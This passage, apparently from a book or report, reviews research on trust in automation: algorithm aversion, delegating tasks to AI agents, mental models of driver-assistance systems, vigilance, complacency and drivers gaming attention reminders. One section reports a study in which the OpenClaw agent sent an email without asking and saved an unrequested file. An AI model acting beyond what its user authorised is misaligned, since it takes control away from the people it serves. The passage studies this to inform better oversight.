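In the first, 361 people acted as university admissions officers and used real application data to forecast how well business students had done. One group began by watching a statistical model make 15 forecasts, and learned after each how the student had performed. Another group made 15 forecasts themselves, a third saw their own forecasts alongside the model's, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students. Each forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual percentile earned a dollar.

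People who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the human forecaster. The same thing happened in a later experiment where participants chose between the model's forecasts and another person's, so pride in their own judgement can't fully explain the result. Dietvorst and colleagues argue that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. For example, drivers may stop trusting a satnav that picks a slow route to work, but still trust their own judgement after picking one themselves.

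Giving up on a machine after seeing it fail is often sensible, especially if the failure shows that it can't do the job, but it was a poor choice here because the alternative made larger errors. Dietvorst and colleagues cite an analysis of 136 studies of human health and behaviour in which algorithms were on average 10% more accurate than human forecasters. One sign of algorithm aversion is remembering the program's errors without ever having counted one's own.

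Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), by contrast, found that people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from other people, which they named algorithm appreciation. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues review both sets of results in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) and think the type of task explains much of the conflict. People rely less on algorithms for tasks they regard as subjective, such as those that depend on taste or feeling. They also resist medical AI partly because they fear it will overlook what is unusual about their case.

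The experiments also differed in what people had to do. Someone who receives advice can still ignore it, so they keep control even if they give it a lot of weight. The admissions officers had to let the model make all ten forecasts or none. Aversion was strongest in people who had just seen the model's errors, so people might welcome an algorithm's advice at first and turn against it after seeing it make mistakes.

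Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016) that even a little control makes people less averse to using an algorithm. In three experiments, people earned money for accurate forecasts and could use their own or an algorithm's. They were more willing to use the algorithm if they could move its forecast up or down by a few points, and they were less likely to lose confidence in it after seeing its results. But their changes often made the forecast worse.

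### Which tasks people want to keep

In *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, Lubars and Tan (2019) suggest that whether someone wants to delegate a task to AI may depend on four factors: the person's motivation to do the task, its difficulty, its risk, and the person's trust in the machine. They tested this with about 1,000 online responses covering 100 tasks, from cleaning the house to diagnosing cancer. In half the responses, people imagined doing the task themselves, and in the other half they imagined asking someone else to do it. Respondents rated the task and then chose one of four arrangements: the person alone, the person leading with the AI's help, the AI leading with the person's help, or the AI alone.

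The table gives the results for tasks that people imagined doing themselves. A positive correlation means that people with higher ratings wanted the AI to do more.

| Factor | What people rated | Correlation with wanting more AI control |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Enjoyment, wish to master the task, its value | None reliable |
| Difficulty | Social skill, creativity, effort, expertise, confidence in their own ability | Social skill −0.30, creativity −0.22, others none reliable |
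| Risk | Accountability, uncertainty, harm if it fails | None reliable |
| Trust | Machine's ability, its fit with their interests, need for explanations | Ability 0.52, fit 0.48, explanations none reliable |

Most people wanted some help from AI, but usually with a person in charge. None of the 100 tasks had an average rating that favoured the AI alone. Cleaning the house was among the most divisive tasks, which fits the finding that only some people value the chore.

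Motivation may matter for particular tasks even though it had no reliable effect overall. On a scale from 1 (the person does the task alone) to 4 (the AI does it alone), reading a bedtime story to one's child scored 1.8 and scheduling an important business meeting scored 3.0, although people considered the meeting riskier. Only about five people rated each task, so these scores are only rough examples.

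Trust predicted people's preferences best, but this is unsurprising, since anyone who believes a machine can do a task reliably has a reason to let it do more. Lubars and Tan did not compare people's trust with how well any machine performed.

Wheeler and colleagues asked similar questions between April and July 2026, when people could already use agents that complete whole tasks. They surveyed 289 American adults about 45 scenarios in nine areas of life. For one scenario from each area, each person rated how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. People chose the entire task in 15% of answers and none of it in 16%.

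On a scale from 0 (give the AI none of the task) to 4 (give it all), travel averaged 2.40 and communication 2.37, while mental health and emotional support had the lowest average, 1.51. People were divided on personal finance, where 17% of answers were to give the AI the whole task and 19% were to give it none.

Trust was again the strongest predictor. With other factors held constant, each additional point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with 0.47 more points of desired delegation. People also wanted to delegate more if they were happy for the AI to take the lead, had already used AI for that task, or expected to save money. Those who feared that life would become less exciting or fulfilling wanted to delegate less. The survey can't show that using AI makes people more willing to delegate, because people who like delegating are also more likely to have tried AI.

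Once the other factors were taken into account, neither worry about privacy nor a task's effect on the well-being of people they cared about predicted how much people wanted to delegate. Lubars and Tan had also found no reliable link between risk and the wish to delegate, and in the experiment by Dizon and colleagues, students delegated deletions about as readily as look-ups. So people may hand over a serious task because they trust the machine, without giving much separate thought to the consequences of an error.

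Everyone who was willing to let the AI do at least a little also described how it should do the task. In about two thirds of the usable answers, people asked for help or collaboration. In nearly half, they asked the AI to carry out the work, and in a quarter they asked for both. One person wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Another was happy for an agent to cancel subscriptions as long as it proved it had done so.

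Wheeler and colleagues call this bounded autonomy, in which the AI does much of the work while people keep some involvement or the final decision. But only 8.8% of the usable answers explicitly reserved a right to review, choose, override or decide. The question did not mention this right, so some people may have taken it for granted and others may not have thought about it. The respondents were also unusually familiar with AI and were judging imaginary agents that never made mistakes, such as sending something by accident.

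### Imperfect output and unauthorised action

For *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) gave 20 computer science undergraduates five tasks to do with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. The students used it to find a tuition deadline, email a professor, compare internship offers, plan two days of work, and check which version of an assignment to submit. After each task they rated the agent from 1 to 5.

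Students trusted the agent least with the email, rating their trust at 3.10 on average, compared with 3.80 to 3.95 for the other tasks. They also wanted it to ask before acting more than they did for the other tasks, with an average rating of 4.65 compared with 2.40 to 2.85. All 20 students complained that the agent had sent the message without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. Checking the assignment had higher stakes, but the agent only gave an answer, and the students could look at the file before submitting anything.

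Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret. The user regrets that the agent acted beyond what they would have authorised, even if it did the job well. A clumsy schedule is imperfect output, which the student can correct or ignore. Sending a good email before the student has read it is a different problem, which better writing would not solve.

"Unauthorised" doesn't quite fit the email, because the task was to have the agent draft and send it. One student admitted telling the agent to send the message but still thought it should have waited, because "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context". Students had authorised the email before they could read it. The planning task is a clearer example of an unauthorised action. The agent saved a schedule to the student's folder without mentioning it, and eight of the 20 students were surprised to find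 a file they had not asked for.

The email also had the lowest success rating, 3.70, so some of the discomfort may have been about quality. All the students did the tasks in the same order, using a version of the agent that sends email without showing it first. The researchers can't tell whether students objected because they could not take the email back or because another person would read it. The study had only 20 students, all from one university, so it is better evidence that this kind of regret exists than of how common it is.

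These students sound more cautious than those in the experiment by Dizon and colleagues, but they gave their opinion after an email had gone out. People may not think about whether they can undo an action until they have watched a machine take it.

### What a veto requires

People often accept automation on condition that they can still say no, but they may not be able to use that veto well. A student can judge a draft email to a professor because they know the professor and what the message is for. If the same student has to approve a change to a program they can't read, they can still reject it, but they have no basis for deciding whether they should. They would need to keep more of that task or get help from someone who can read the program.

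People may want a veto over a result without wanting to check it themselves. The students in Pochampally and colleagues' study had a much stronger desire to approve the email than the other tasks. They were also asked how much they wanted to verify each result themselves, and the email scored 3.80 while the other tasks scored between 3.15 and 3.65. Those differences could be due to chance in so small a group.

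Control can also make people more comfortable without improving the result. In the later experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, forecasters accepted an algorithm more readily when they could adjust it, but their changes often made its forecasts worse. A company that adds an approval step may therefore gain willing users before anyone knows whether the step catches errors.

Before relying on a veto, a person can try to name a mistake that would make them refuse, and say where they would see it. For an email to a professor, that might be the wrong deadline in the second line of the draft. A person who can't think of an example will probably approve whatever the system produces.

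## Learning what the machine can and cannot do

To predict a machine's likely mistakes, a person needs some idea of how it fails. That idea is part of their mental model, which works as a set of expectations about what the machine will do. For example, a driver might expect the car to slow down if the car ahead brakes, and to stop steering if the lane markings disappear. People usually start forming these expectations before they use the machine, from its name, its advertising and what others tell them. Using the machine leads them to revise their expectations, which doesn't always make them more accurate.

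### Names, advertising and manuals

In *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, Singer and Jenness (2020) tested how much the first impression matters. They taught 90 people to use the same Cadillac, but replaced the name of its Super Cruise system with one of two invented names. Half learned about "DriveAssist" from material that emphasized the system's limits and the driver's responsibility, while the rest learned about "AutonoDrive" from material that emphasized what the system could do. Both versions gave the same essential safety information, and neither contained anything false. But the AutonoDrive booklet showed a smiling driver with hands behind their head, and the narrator of its video read the limitations quickly in a flat voice.

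Before anyone had driven the car, the researchers described eight possible collisions, such as one with a deer walking towards the lane. The AutonoDrive group was more confident in all eight cases that the car would avoid the crash by itself. They were also more likely to believe that the system responded to vehicles behind and beside the car, which it does not. Yet 88 of the 90 participants knew that the driver has to watch the road the whole time. People who know this rule but overestimate the machine may come to see the rule as a formality.

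The experiment changed the name, the pictures and the tone together, so it can't isolate the effect of the name. IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* describes a 2019 survey about system names, in which 6% of drivers thought it would be fine to nap while using "Autopilot", compared with 3% for the other systems.

California's vehicle regulator ruled in December 2025 that "Autopilot" was a misleading and unlawful name for Tesla's driver assistance, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). The judge in the case wrote that Tesla's naming "follows a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (quoted in Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing*, 2026). Tesla had also advertised trips "with no action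 required by the person in the driver's seat". The company first added "(Supervised)" to the name "Full Self-Driving", and by February 2026 it had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. We don't know from the ruling how many drivers the words misled.

Advertisements can give the same impression without stating it. At the March 2026 hearing on the two fatal Ford crashes, Jennifer Homendy showed a Ford commercial in which a mother in the driver's seat pretends to conduct a symphony with her eyes closed, according to an Associated Press report carried by WDBO.

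Many people in the industry share the concern. In a survey published in July 2026, two thirds of more than 1,000 transport specialists in ten countries said that advertising overstated what driver-assistance systems can do, according to The Business Times' *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety*. Economist Enterprise conducted the survey, and the Italian brake maker Brembo paid for it. Respondents also ranked misuse by drivers as a greater danger than mechanical problems, a result that favours Brembo because it makes mechanical parts. Brembo has less obvious reason to want the result about advertising, but the survey measured only professional opinion and did not check the advertisements against what the cars can do.

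Dealers and manuals don't reliably correct a false impression. Singer and Jenness cite blind interviews with salespeople for six car brands around Boston. Many of the salespeople gave inadequate or inaccurate information about safety-critical systems. Michael Graham, the NTSB's vice chair, said at the 2026 hearing that some systems have difficulty detecting stationary vehicles. He said carmakers tell drivers this only in the owner's manual, which many people don't read in full.

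### What a smooth drive teaches

After the training, Singer and Jenness's participants drove the Cadillac for about 35 minutes on a quiet motorway. Before the drive, 27% of the DriveAssist group wrongly believed the car would slow down for a tight curve if they had set its speed too high, and afterwards 62% did. The researchers asked about 18 driving situations, and every statistically significant change was an increase in confidence. The AutonoDrive group even became more confident about driving in heavy snow, although the drives took place in Maryland between August and October.

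A driver can learn little about rare failures from a good record. Suppose one car mishandles one trip in 1,000 and another mishandles one in 10,000. The chance of 100 trips without a failure is about 90% in the first car and 99% in the second, so a driver will probably see no failures in either, though the second car is ten times more reliable. To be 95% sure that a car fails on fewer than one trip in 1,000, a driver would need about 3,000 trips without a failure, which takes about four years at two trips a day. A software update could change the car during that time.

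The trips also have to include the situation that causes trouble. In both Ford crashes that the NTSB investigated, the car was travelling at over 70 mph at night when it hit a stationary vehicle in its lane. The board concluded that this combination was probably beyond the car's collision-avoidance systems. A driver could use such a car for years without coming across a stopped vehicle at night, and so have no reason from experience to expect a problem.

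Reading the manual may help only for a while. In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015) had 15 people read the manual for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a distance from the car ahead. The participants then drove the same route ten times in two months. Their trust in the system levelled off after the fifth drive, about three and a half hours of driving. Limitations they had read about but never encountered tended to disappear from their mental models. Beggiato and colleagues recommend reminding drivers of these limitations periodically.

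People learn more about a machine's limits when it fails, though failures may not change how much they trust it. In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015), drivers who experienced a failure of the system developed more accurate mental models of it, but their trust stayed the same.

Some drivers learn more than others from owning a car with automated features. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers’ Mental Models* (2022) followed 39 people who had just bought their first car with adaptive cruise control. Over six months their understanding improved on average, mainly because they learned more about the system's limitations. But the drivers with low knowledge did not improve, and some got worse. The researchers worried most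 about drivers who knew little and were highly confident. Drivers' scores on the knowledge test did not predict how they handled difficult situations in a simulator at the end, though with so few drivers the study could easily have missed a real link.

### Calibrated trust

Nobody has a complete mental model of a complicated machine. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, argue that people rely on trust to fill the gap. They define trust as an attitude: the expectation that a machine or person will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. It can have three bases:

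- **Performance** is what the machine does, including how reliably it has done it so far.
- **Process** is how the machine works, and whether its methods suit the situation.
- **Purpose** is why its designers built it, and whether the person is using it for that.

A hundred smooth trips give a driver evidence about a car's performance. Knowing that the car finds its lane by looking for painted lines is knowledge of process, and knowing that it is meant for motorways is knowledge of purpose. Unlike someone who has only counted smooth trips, a driver who knows about the painted lines can predict trouble on a road where the paint has worn away, even if the car has never failed before.

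Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the machine is at the task. Lee and See give the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as an example of too much trust. Its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course and ran aground without the crew intervening. They give an example of too little trust from paper mills, where operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

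A person's trust in a machine can also be roughly right on average but vary too little between tasks or situations. Lee and See use "resolution" for how precisely trust matches differences in capability, and "specificity" for whether it is tied to particular functions and moments. Suppose an AI agent gets 99% of spelling corrections right but only 80% of spreadsheet formulas. A user who assumes it is right about 90% of the time will waste effort checking the spelling and check too few formulas. A driver makes the same mistake by trusting a car's automation as much in roadworks as on the open motorway.

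Lee later questioned whether calibration is the right goal. *Trusting Automation*, which he wrote with Erin Chiou, argues that designers should support a continuing process of trusting, because the relationship between person and machine matters more as automation becomes more capable. That may suit an agent that can ask what its user wants, but a driver still needs to know if their car can't detect a stopped vehicle at 70 mph.

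### What owners think they may do

*Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2023) reports a 2021 IIHS survey of 604 American owners who regularly used one of three Level 2 systems: Cadillac's Super Cruise, Tesla's Autopilot or Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. IIHS published the main results in 2022. The figures in brackets are for driving with the system off.

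| Owners who said they | Super Cruise | Autopilot | ProPILOT Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Were comfortable letting the car drive without watching the road | 53% | 42% | 12% |
| Thought texting was safe with the system on | 60% (2%) | 32% (3%) | 14% (2%) |
| Thought looking away for more than a few seconds was safe | 76% (9%) | 36% (4%) | 27% (5%) |
| Thought watching videos was safe | 17% (1%) | 16% (3%) | 5% (2%) |

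IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) suggests that design and marketing contributed to the differences. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, and its television commercials showed them clapping along to a song. But most Super Cruise owners were over 50, while a quarter of Autopilot owners were under 35. Also, 90% of Super Cruise owners answered by phone, compared with only a third of Autopilot owners, and people may answer differently online. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the system from that of the people who buy it.

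Drivers may be comfortable doing something they know is not allowed. Nearly all the Super Cruise owners who were comfortable not watching the road said this applied to free-flowing motorway traffic, so they had some idea of where the system works best. They were wrong to think that a car no longer needs a driver's attention because it usually drives well there. Almost all of Singer and Jenness's participants knew that the driver must still pay attention, but they had just finished their training, while most of the Super Cruise owners had had their cars for more than a year.

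A newer survey, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026), surveyed about 2,000 people a year and covers drivers in general rather than owners. Their trust in Level 2 to make a crash less likely rose over the period, while trust in Levels 4 and 5 fell. Every concern about Level 2 became less common. By 2025, 44% were very or extremely concerned about relying on it too much, and 25% about being confused about how to use it. These answers don't show whether drivers had learned more, because the survey did not test their knowledge and the analysis left out people who said they understood little about the levels.

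### Mode confusion

A person may understand each of a machine's functions and still be wrong about which one is on. Research on airline cockpits made this problem well known. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied pilots using the flight management system, a computer that can fly much of a route in several modes. *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode* (1995), by the same researchers, explains that this flexibility requires pilots to know more about how the system works and to keep track of which mode it is in and what it is doing.

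A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode but is wrong in the machine's current mode. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the book *Behind Human Error*, points out that it requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a device that responds differently to the same input depending on the mode, so the user is not solely to blame.

An Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg in January 1992, killing 87 people, probably because the crew entered a descent angle while the autopilot was in vertical-speed mode. Pilots used the same knob to set either one. In angle mode, 3.3 meant a descent of 3.3 degrees, or roughly 800 feet a minute at approach speed. In vertical-speed mode, the display showed 33 for a descent of 3,300 feet a minute, about four times as fast. The aircraft descended at about the faster rate and hit a mountain. French investigators considered this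 mistake one of their main explanations but could not be certain of the cause.

Drivers can make a similar mistake about steering. When a driver steers within the lane, Super Cruise suspends its own steering and resumes when the driver stops. According to Mueller and colleagues, the lane centring in Tesla's Autopilot switches off entirely and does not resume. Someone used to Super Cruise who borrows a Tesla might steer around debris and then relax their grip, expecting the car to resume steering.

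Some drivers in the survey showed this confusion. Mueller and colleagues asked Super Cruise and Autopilot users whether the system had ever shut off and would not restart, which is the penalty for ignoring warnings to pay attention. Seven drivers instead described times when it had only paused or switched off because they had steered or pressed the accelerator. The question was not designed to find mode confusion, so this small number is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

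The same thing can happen with an AI agent that has one mode for proposing changes and another for making them. A user who thinks the agent is only proposing changes may type "yes, delete those" as a comment on the plan, and lose the files.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People also think they understand how machines work in more detail than they do, which *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (Rozenblit and Keil, 2002) calls the illusion of explanatory depth. In the basic experiment, students rated their understanding of devices such as a zip, a cylinder lock and a flush toilet on a seven-point scale. They gave themselves lower ratings after writing step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices work.

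The students were much less overconfident about facts, such as the names of capital cities, and showed little or no overconfidence about procedures or the plots of films. Rozenblit and Keil also found that the illusion was stronger for devices with more visible parts. They suggested that people mistake seeing a mechanism for being able to explain it.

People have this illusion even about devices they use every day, such as zips and toilets. Lawson (2006), in *The science of cycology*, found that people, including some regular cyclists, often made mistakes about where a bicycle's chain and pedals go. But most people can use a zip well without being able to explain it. The experiments measured knowledge of how devices work, whereas someone supervising a machine mainly needs to know when it will fail. A driver can know that the car fails to detect stationary vehicles without knowing anything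 about radar.

It is also unclear how strong the illusion is for software, whose working parts are invisible. Rozenblit and Keil's finding suggests it might be weaker. The AAA Foundation's 2022 study of owners, some of them overconfident, is closer evidence for cars and suggests that some people do overestimate what they know. The finding about procedures may explain part of this. Drivers can judge quite accurately whether they know how to switch a system on, and may mistake that knowledge for an understanding of the system.

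### What a home robot records

The owner of a robot vacuum can see whether the floor is clean but not what the robot recorded while cleaning it. Many models map the home, and some have cameras and microphones. The robot may send this data to its maker, and the owner then has no practical way to track what happens to it.

In February 2026, The Verge reported that Sammy Azdoufal, who wanted to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum with a game controller, had found that he could access about 7,000 robots belonging to other people. He could see through their cameras, listen through their microphones and watch them draw floor plans. The other owners could not have detected this access from how their robots cleaned. DJI said it had since fixed the flaw.

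Data can also leak when a robot works as its maker intended. MIT Technology Review reported in December 2022 that pictures from test versions of iRobot's Roomba, including one of a woman on a toilet, had appeared in private social media groups. iRobot had sent the images to Scale AI, which pays people to label pictures so that software can learn from them, and some of these workers had shared the images. iRobot said that these were development models and that the people using them had agreed to send it video, but a person can agree to that without knowing that a stranger will look at the recording. Some testers later told the magazine that they felt misled.

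Owners would not have discovered either problem from years of clean floors. They can avoid some of the risk by choosing a robot without a camera, or by keeping the robot off the internet if it works offline. Otherwise they depend on security researchers, journalists and the maker to tell them what data the robot sends.

### Questions that test a user's knowledge

Asking people to predict what a machine will do reveals more about their understanding than asking whether they understand it, which mostly measures their confidence. The example answers below are for the 2018 version of Super Cruise that Singer and Jenness used.

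1. **What is the machine doing now, and what would make it stop?** It is steering and controlling speed. It will stop if the car leaves the mapped motorways or the driver keeps looking away, and it can hand back control without advance notice.
2. **What will it fail to notice?** It does not respond to a car alongside that starts to move into the lane.
3. **What could happen this month that it can't handle, and what would it do?** It might reach a tight curve with its speed set too high. It would not slow down for the curve.
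4. **How do you know?** "The manual says so" is a better answer than "it has never gone wrong". Someone who gives the second answer should also be able to say how often the situation has come up.
5. **Has anything changed since you learned this?** A software update or a different car can make a correct answer wrong.
6. **What does it record, and who can see it?** Super Cruise has a camera pointed at the driver's face. A driver who has never noticed it probably has not asked where the pictures go.

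## Watching a machine that usually works

A driver may know what a Level 2 system fails to detect and still be looking elsewhere when it fails. Watching for rare failures is a task in itself, and the person watching nearly always finds nothing wrong. People do it badly when their attention fades during a long watch or when they turn to something else that seems more important.

### How attention fades on a long watch

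During the Second World War, British radar operators on anti-submarine patrols sometimes missed the faint marks on their screens that showed a submarine. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test to study the problem. Participants watched a pointer that moved round a blank clock face in small jumps, one a second. They had to press a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. This happened 12 times in each half hour of the two-hour test, or about once in every 150 movements.

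Participants missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and between 26% and 28% in each later half hour. Psychologists call this fall in performance the vigilance decrement. These results refine Bainbridge's half-hour limit. People missed some signals even at the start, and most of the decline came early, but they still caught almost three quarters of the signals at the end.

In *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, a commentary without new data, Sharpe and Tyndall argue that perfect vigilance is fundamentally impossible. Whether or not they are right, a job that requires someone to catch every rare failure demands more than Mackworth's participants could do even in their first half hour.

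The clock test is an extreme case, however. A double jump was brief, silent and barely different from an ordinary one, and anyone who missed it had no second chance to see it. A driver has a changing scene to look at, and a stopped car ahead usually stays in view for several seconds. These differences should make hazards easier to notice, but they don't help a driver who is looking at a phone.

### Missing failures while busy with other work

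Pilots and plant operators usually have other things to do while they watch a machine. To study this, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. Participants tracked a target and managed the fuel by hand while a program monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They were also supposed to notice any malfunctions the program missed, and it did miss some.

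For some participants, the program caught a constant percentage of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the percentage switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes with the program in charge, people whose program had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed. When participants only had to watch the system, they detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the program's reliability varied.

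So people could see the failures and could keep watching for them for half an hour. They missed them because they were also tracking a target and managing fuel. High reliability can't be the whole explanation either, because some of the people with unchanging automation had a program that performed poorly throughout. A program that got better and worse every ten minutes presumably kept giving people a reason to check it that a steady program didn't.

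This seems to conflict with Mackworth's results, since his participants had only one task and still got worse. The difference probably comes from the signals, because a malfunction on a simulated instrument panel may be much easier to spot than a pointer that moves slightly too far. People can apparently keep watch for half an hour if the failures are visible enough and nothing competes for their attention.

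In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey explained a larger body of research in terms of attention. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. A manual task soon goes visibly wrong if neglected, but the automated one usually carries on as before, so people naturally shift their attention to the manual tasks. Each time they check the automation and find nothing wrong, they have a little less reason to check again.

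The review found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. This makes it less likely that drivers will learn to supervise their cars through experience. It also suggests that complacency isn't a character flaw, despite the word's everyday meaning.

Parasuraman and Manzey connect complacency with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of seeking or weighing other evidence. This bias can lead to errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice. The review found automation bias in teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. Someone who accepts a wrong recommendation may never have looked at the evidence against it, so attention is involved here too.

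A Level 2 driver who has only the road and the car to watch is closer to the condition in which people did well, but a driver may also have a navigation screen, a phone and a passenger. Putting the phone away removes one distraction, though on a long, empty road the driver may then struggle to stay alert, as Mackworth's observers did.

### When is a missed failure a sign of complacency?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who study how people supervise machines, objected in 2000 to calling people complacent merely because they had missed a failure. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on aviation safety, quotes their complaint that using the word is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". Someone with several displays to watch can't look at them all at once, so they should look more often at those that change quickly or fail often, and less often at a reliable one. Even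 if they divide their attention as well as possible, they will miss some failures that happen between looks.

Suppose an operator monitors a pump controller that fails about once a year. A failure does no harm unless it lasts ten minutes, so the operator checks the controller every five minutes and spends the rest of the time on displays that need more attention. If the controller fails for 20 seconds and then recovers, the chance that the operator sees the failure is 20 in 300, or about 7%. The operator will miss about 93% of such failures despite watching as closely as the job requires, so an investigator who counted only the missed failures would be wrong to call the operator complacent.

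The objection also applies to the 1993 experiment if the only evidence is how many failures people caught. Participants with an unchanging program may have sensibly decided to concentrate on the tracking and the fuel, while those whose program kept changing had a better reason to check it.

To show that someone was complacent, a researcher can record how often they checked the machine, using an eye tracker, and compare that with how often they should have checked. How often they should have checked depends on what they could have known about the failure rate, the possible harm and their other work. It helps to set this standard before a failure happens, because any gap between checks seems too long once something has gone wrong during it. If the person checked too seldom, the researcher still needs a comparison with manual work to show that the automation was responsible, since people also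 neglect things they do by hand.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tries to supply the missing standard. It models the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, and assigns a penalty for departing from it. Applied to data from an earlier experiment, the model assigned higher penalties to the monitoring of people with constant, highly reliable automation. This is better evidence of complacency than a count of missed failures, though it depends on the penalties that the modellers chose.

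The model also implied that people should look equally often however reliable the automation is, which seems to contradict Moray and Inagaki. But that result may hold only for the simulation the model describes. If one pump controller fails every hour and another once a year, an operator should look at the first more often, all else being equal.

For Level 2 driving, the standard is easier to state, because the driver's role is to supervise constantly. Drivers can't do this literally, since they also have to check their mirrors and speed. The NTSB cites American guidelines for in-car screens, which recommend that no single glance away from the road last more than two seconds. This standard is rough, but it lets researchers judge how well drivers are watching by filming them, without waiting for a crash.

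### A month with Volvo's Pilot Assist

The IIHS and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent cars to volunteers for a month and recorded how they drove. In the first of these trials, described in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), ten people from Massachusetts drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system. The researchers looked for signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or adjusting console controls.

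After a month of using the system, the drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. The IIHS had originally reported that disengagement a little more than doubled, but it corrected its figures after finding errors in how it had classified the video and reviewing all the Volvo footage again. The ratios don't show how much of the time drivers did either. If drivers almost never took both hands off the wheel in the first week, they could do so 17 times as often and still hold it for most of the trip.

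*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) is a larger analysis, covering 29 people in three groups. Volvo updated the car's software during the three years of data collection, and the researchers changed how they recruited volunteers. All versions of the system required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

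| Group | Drivers | Software | Distraction with Pilot Assist on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | Before the updates | Higher in the second half of the month |
| B | 10 | Improved lane centring | Higher in the second half of the month |
| C | 9, all frequent motorway drivers | Improved lane centring and new attention reminders | High all month |

In every group, drivers ate, groomed themselves or used electronic devices more often with Pilot Assist on than without it. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), Group C drivers, who had the newest attention reminders, were still distracted for more than 30% of the time they used the system.

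Reagan and colleagues had not expected Group C to be so distracted from the beginning. They suggest that these drivers became comfortable sooner because they spent so much time on roads where the system works well. The NTSB's crash report cites Reagan's research to support the claim that newer systems, which can steer for longer without interruption, lead to more distraction. But Reagan told the IIHS that the team could not be sure the software explained the differences. Group C had both newer software and more motorway driving than the others, and nine people are too few to separate their effects.

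It is also unclear how much of the distraction was due to Pilot Assist. Drivers chose when to use it, and someone who wanted to eat a sandwich may have switched it on first. Distraction increased in Groups A and B during the month, which suggests that using the system changed their behaviour, though they could also have learned to save such activities for when it was on. In either case, they were neglecting to supervise a system that required it.

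### How drivers learned the timing of Tesla's reminders

In another trial by the IIHS and the AgeLab, 14 people who had never used a Level 2 system drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. They covered a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings to pay attention. That is about one every three miles, or every three minutes at 65 mph.

At the time, Autopilot monitored the driver's attention only with a sensor that detected turning force on the steering wheel. If the sensor detected none for a short time, the car displayed an instruction to turn the wheel slightly. The driver could also respond by tapping the indicator stalk or moving a dial on the wheel. If the driver did not respond, the warnings escalated, and eventually the car slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

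None of these responses requires looking at the road. About half of the warnings came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to detect. The system could therefore warn an attentive driver with a light grip, and might not warn someone reading a message with one hand pulling on the wheel.

Drivers usually responded within about three seconds, and only 72 warnings escalated. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26% and the rate of escalations fell by 64%. The fall in escalations does not show that drivers became more attentive, because they increasingly looked away from the road, did other things and had both hands off the wheel in the period from ten seconds before a reminder to ten seconds after it. They also took their hands off again sooner once the reminder stopped.

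David Harkey, the president of the IIHS, said these results showed how people learn. If drivers learn from a car that paying attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds, they will nudge the wheel. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, thought the escalating warnings were very effective at changing behaviour. However, drivers could meet the system's requirements without watching the road. People might learn a similar habit from an AI agent's permission prompts, because clicking "approve" is the quickest way to make the agent continue.

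An earlier example is a fatal 2016 crash in Williston, Florida. The driver's Tesla had Autopilot on for 37 minutes of the trip. According to the NTSB, the car detected the driver's hands turning the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

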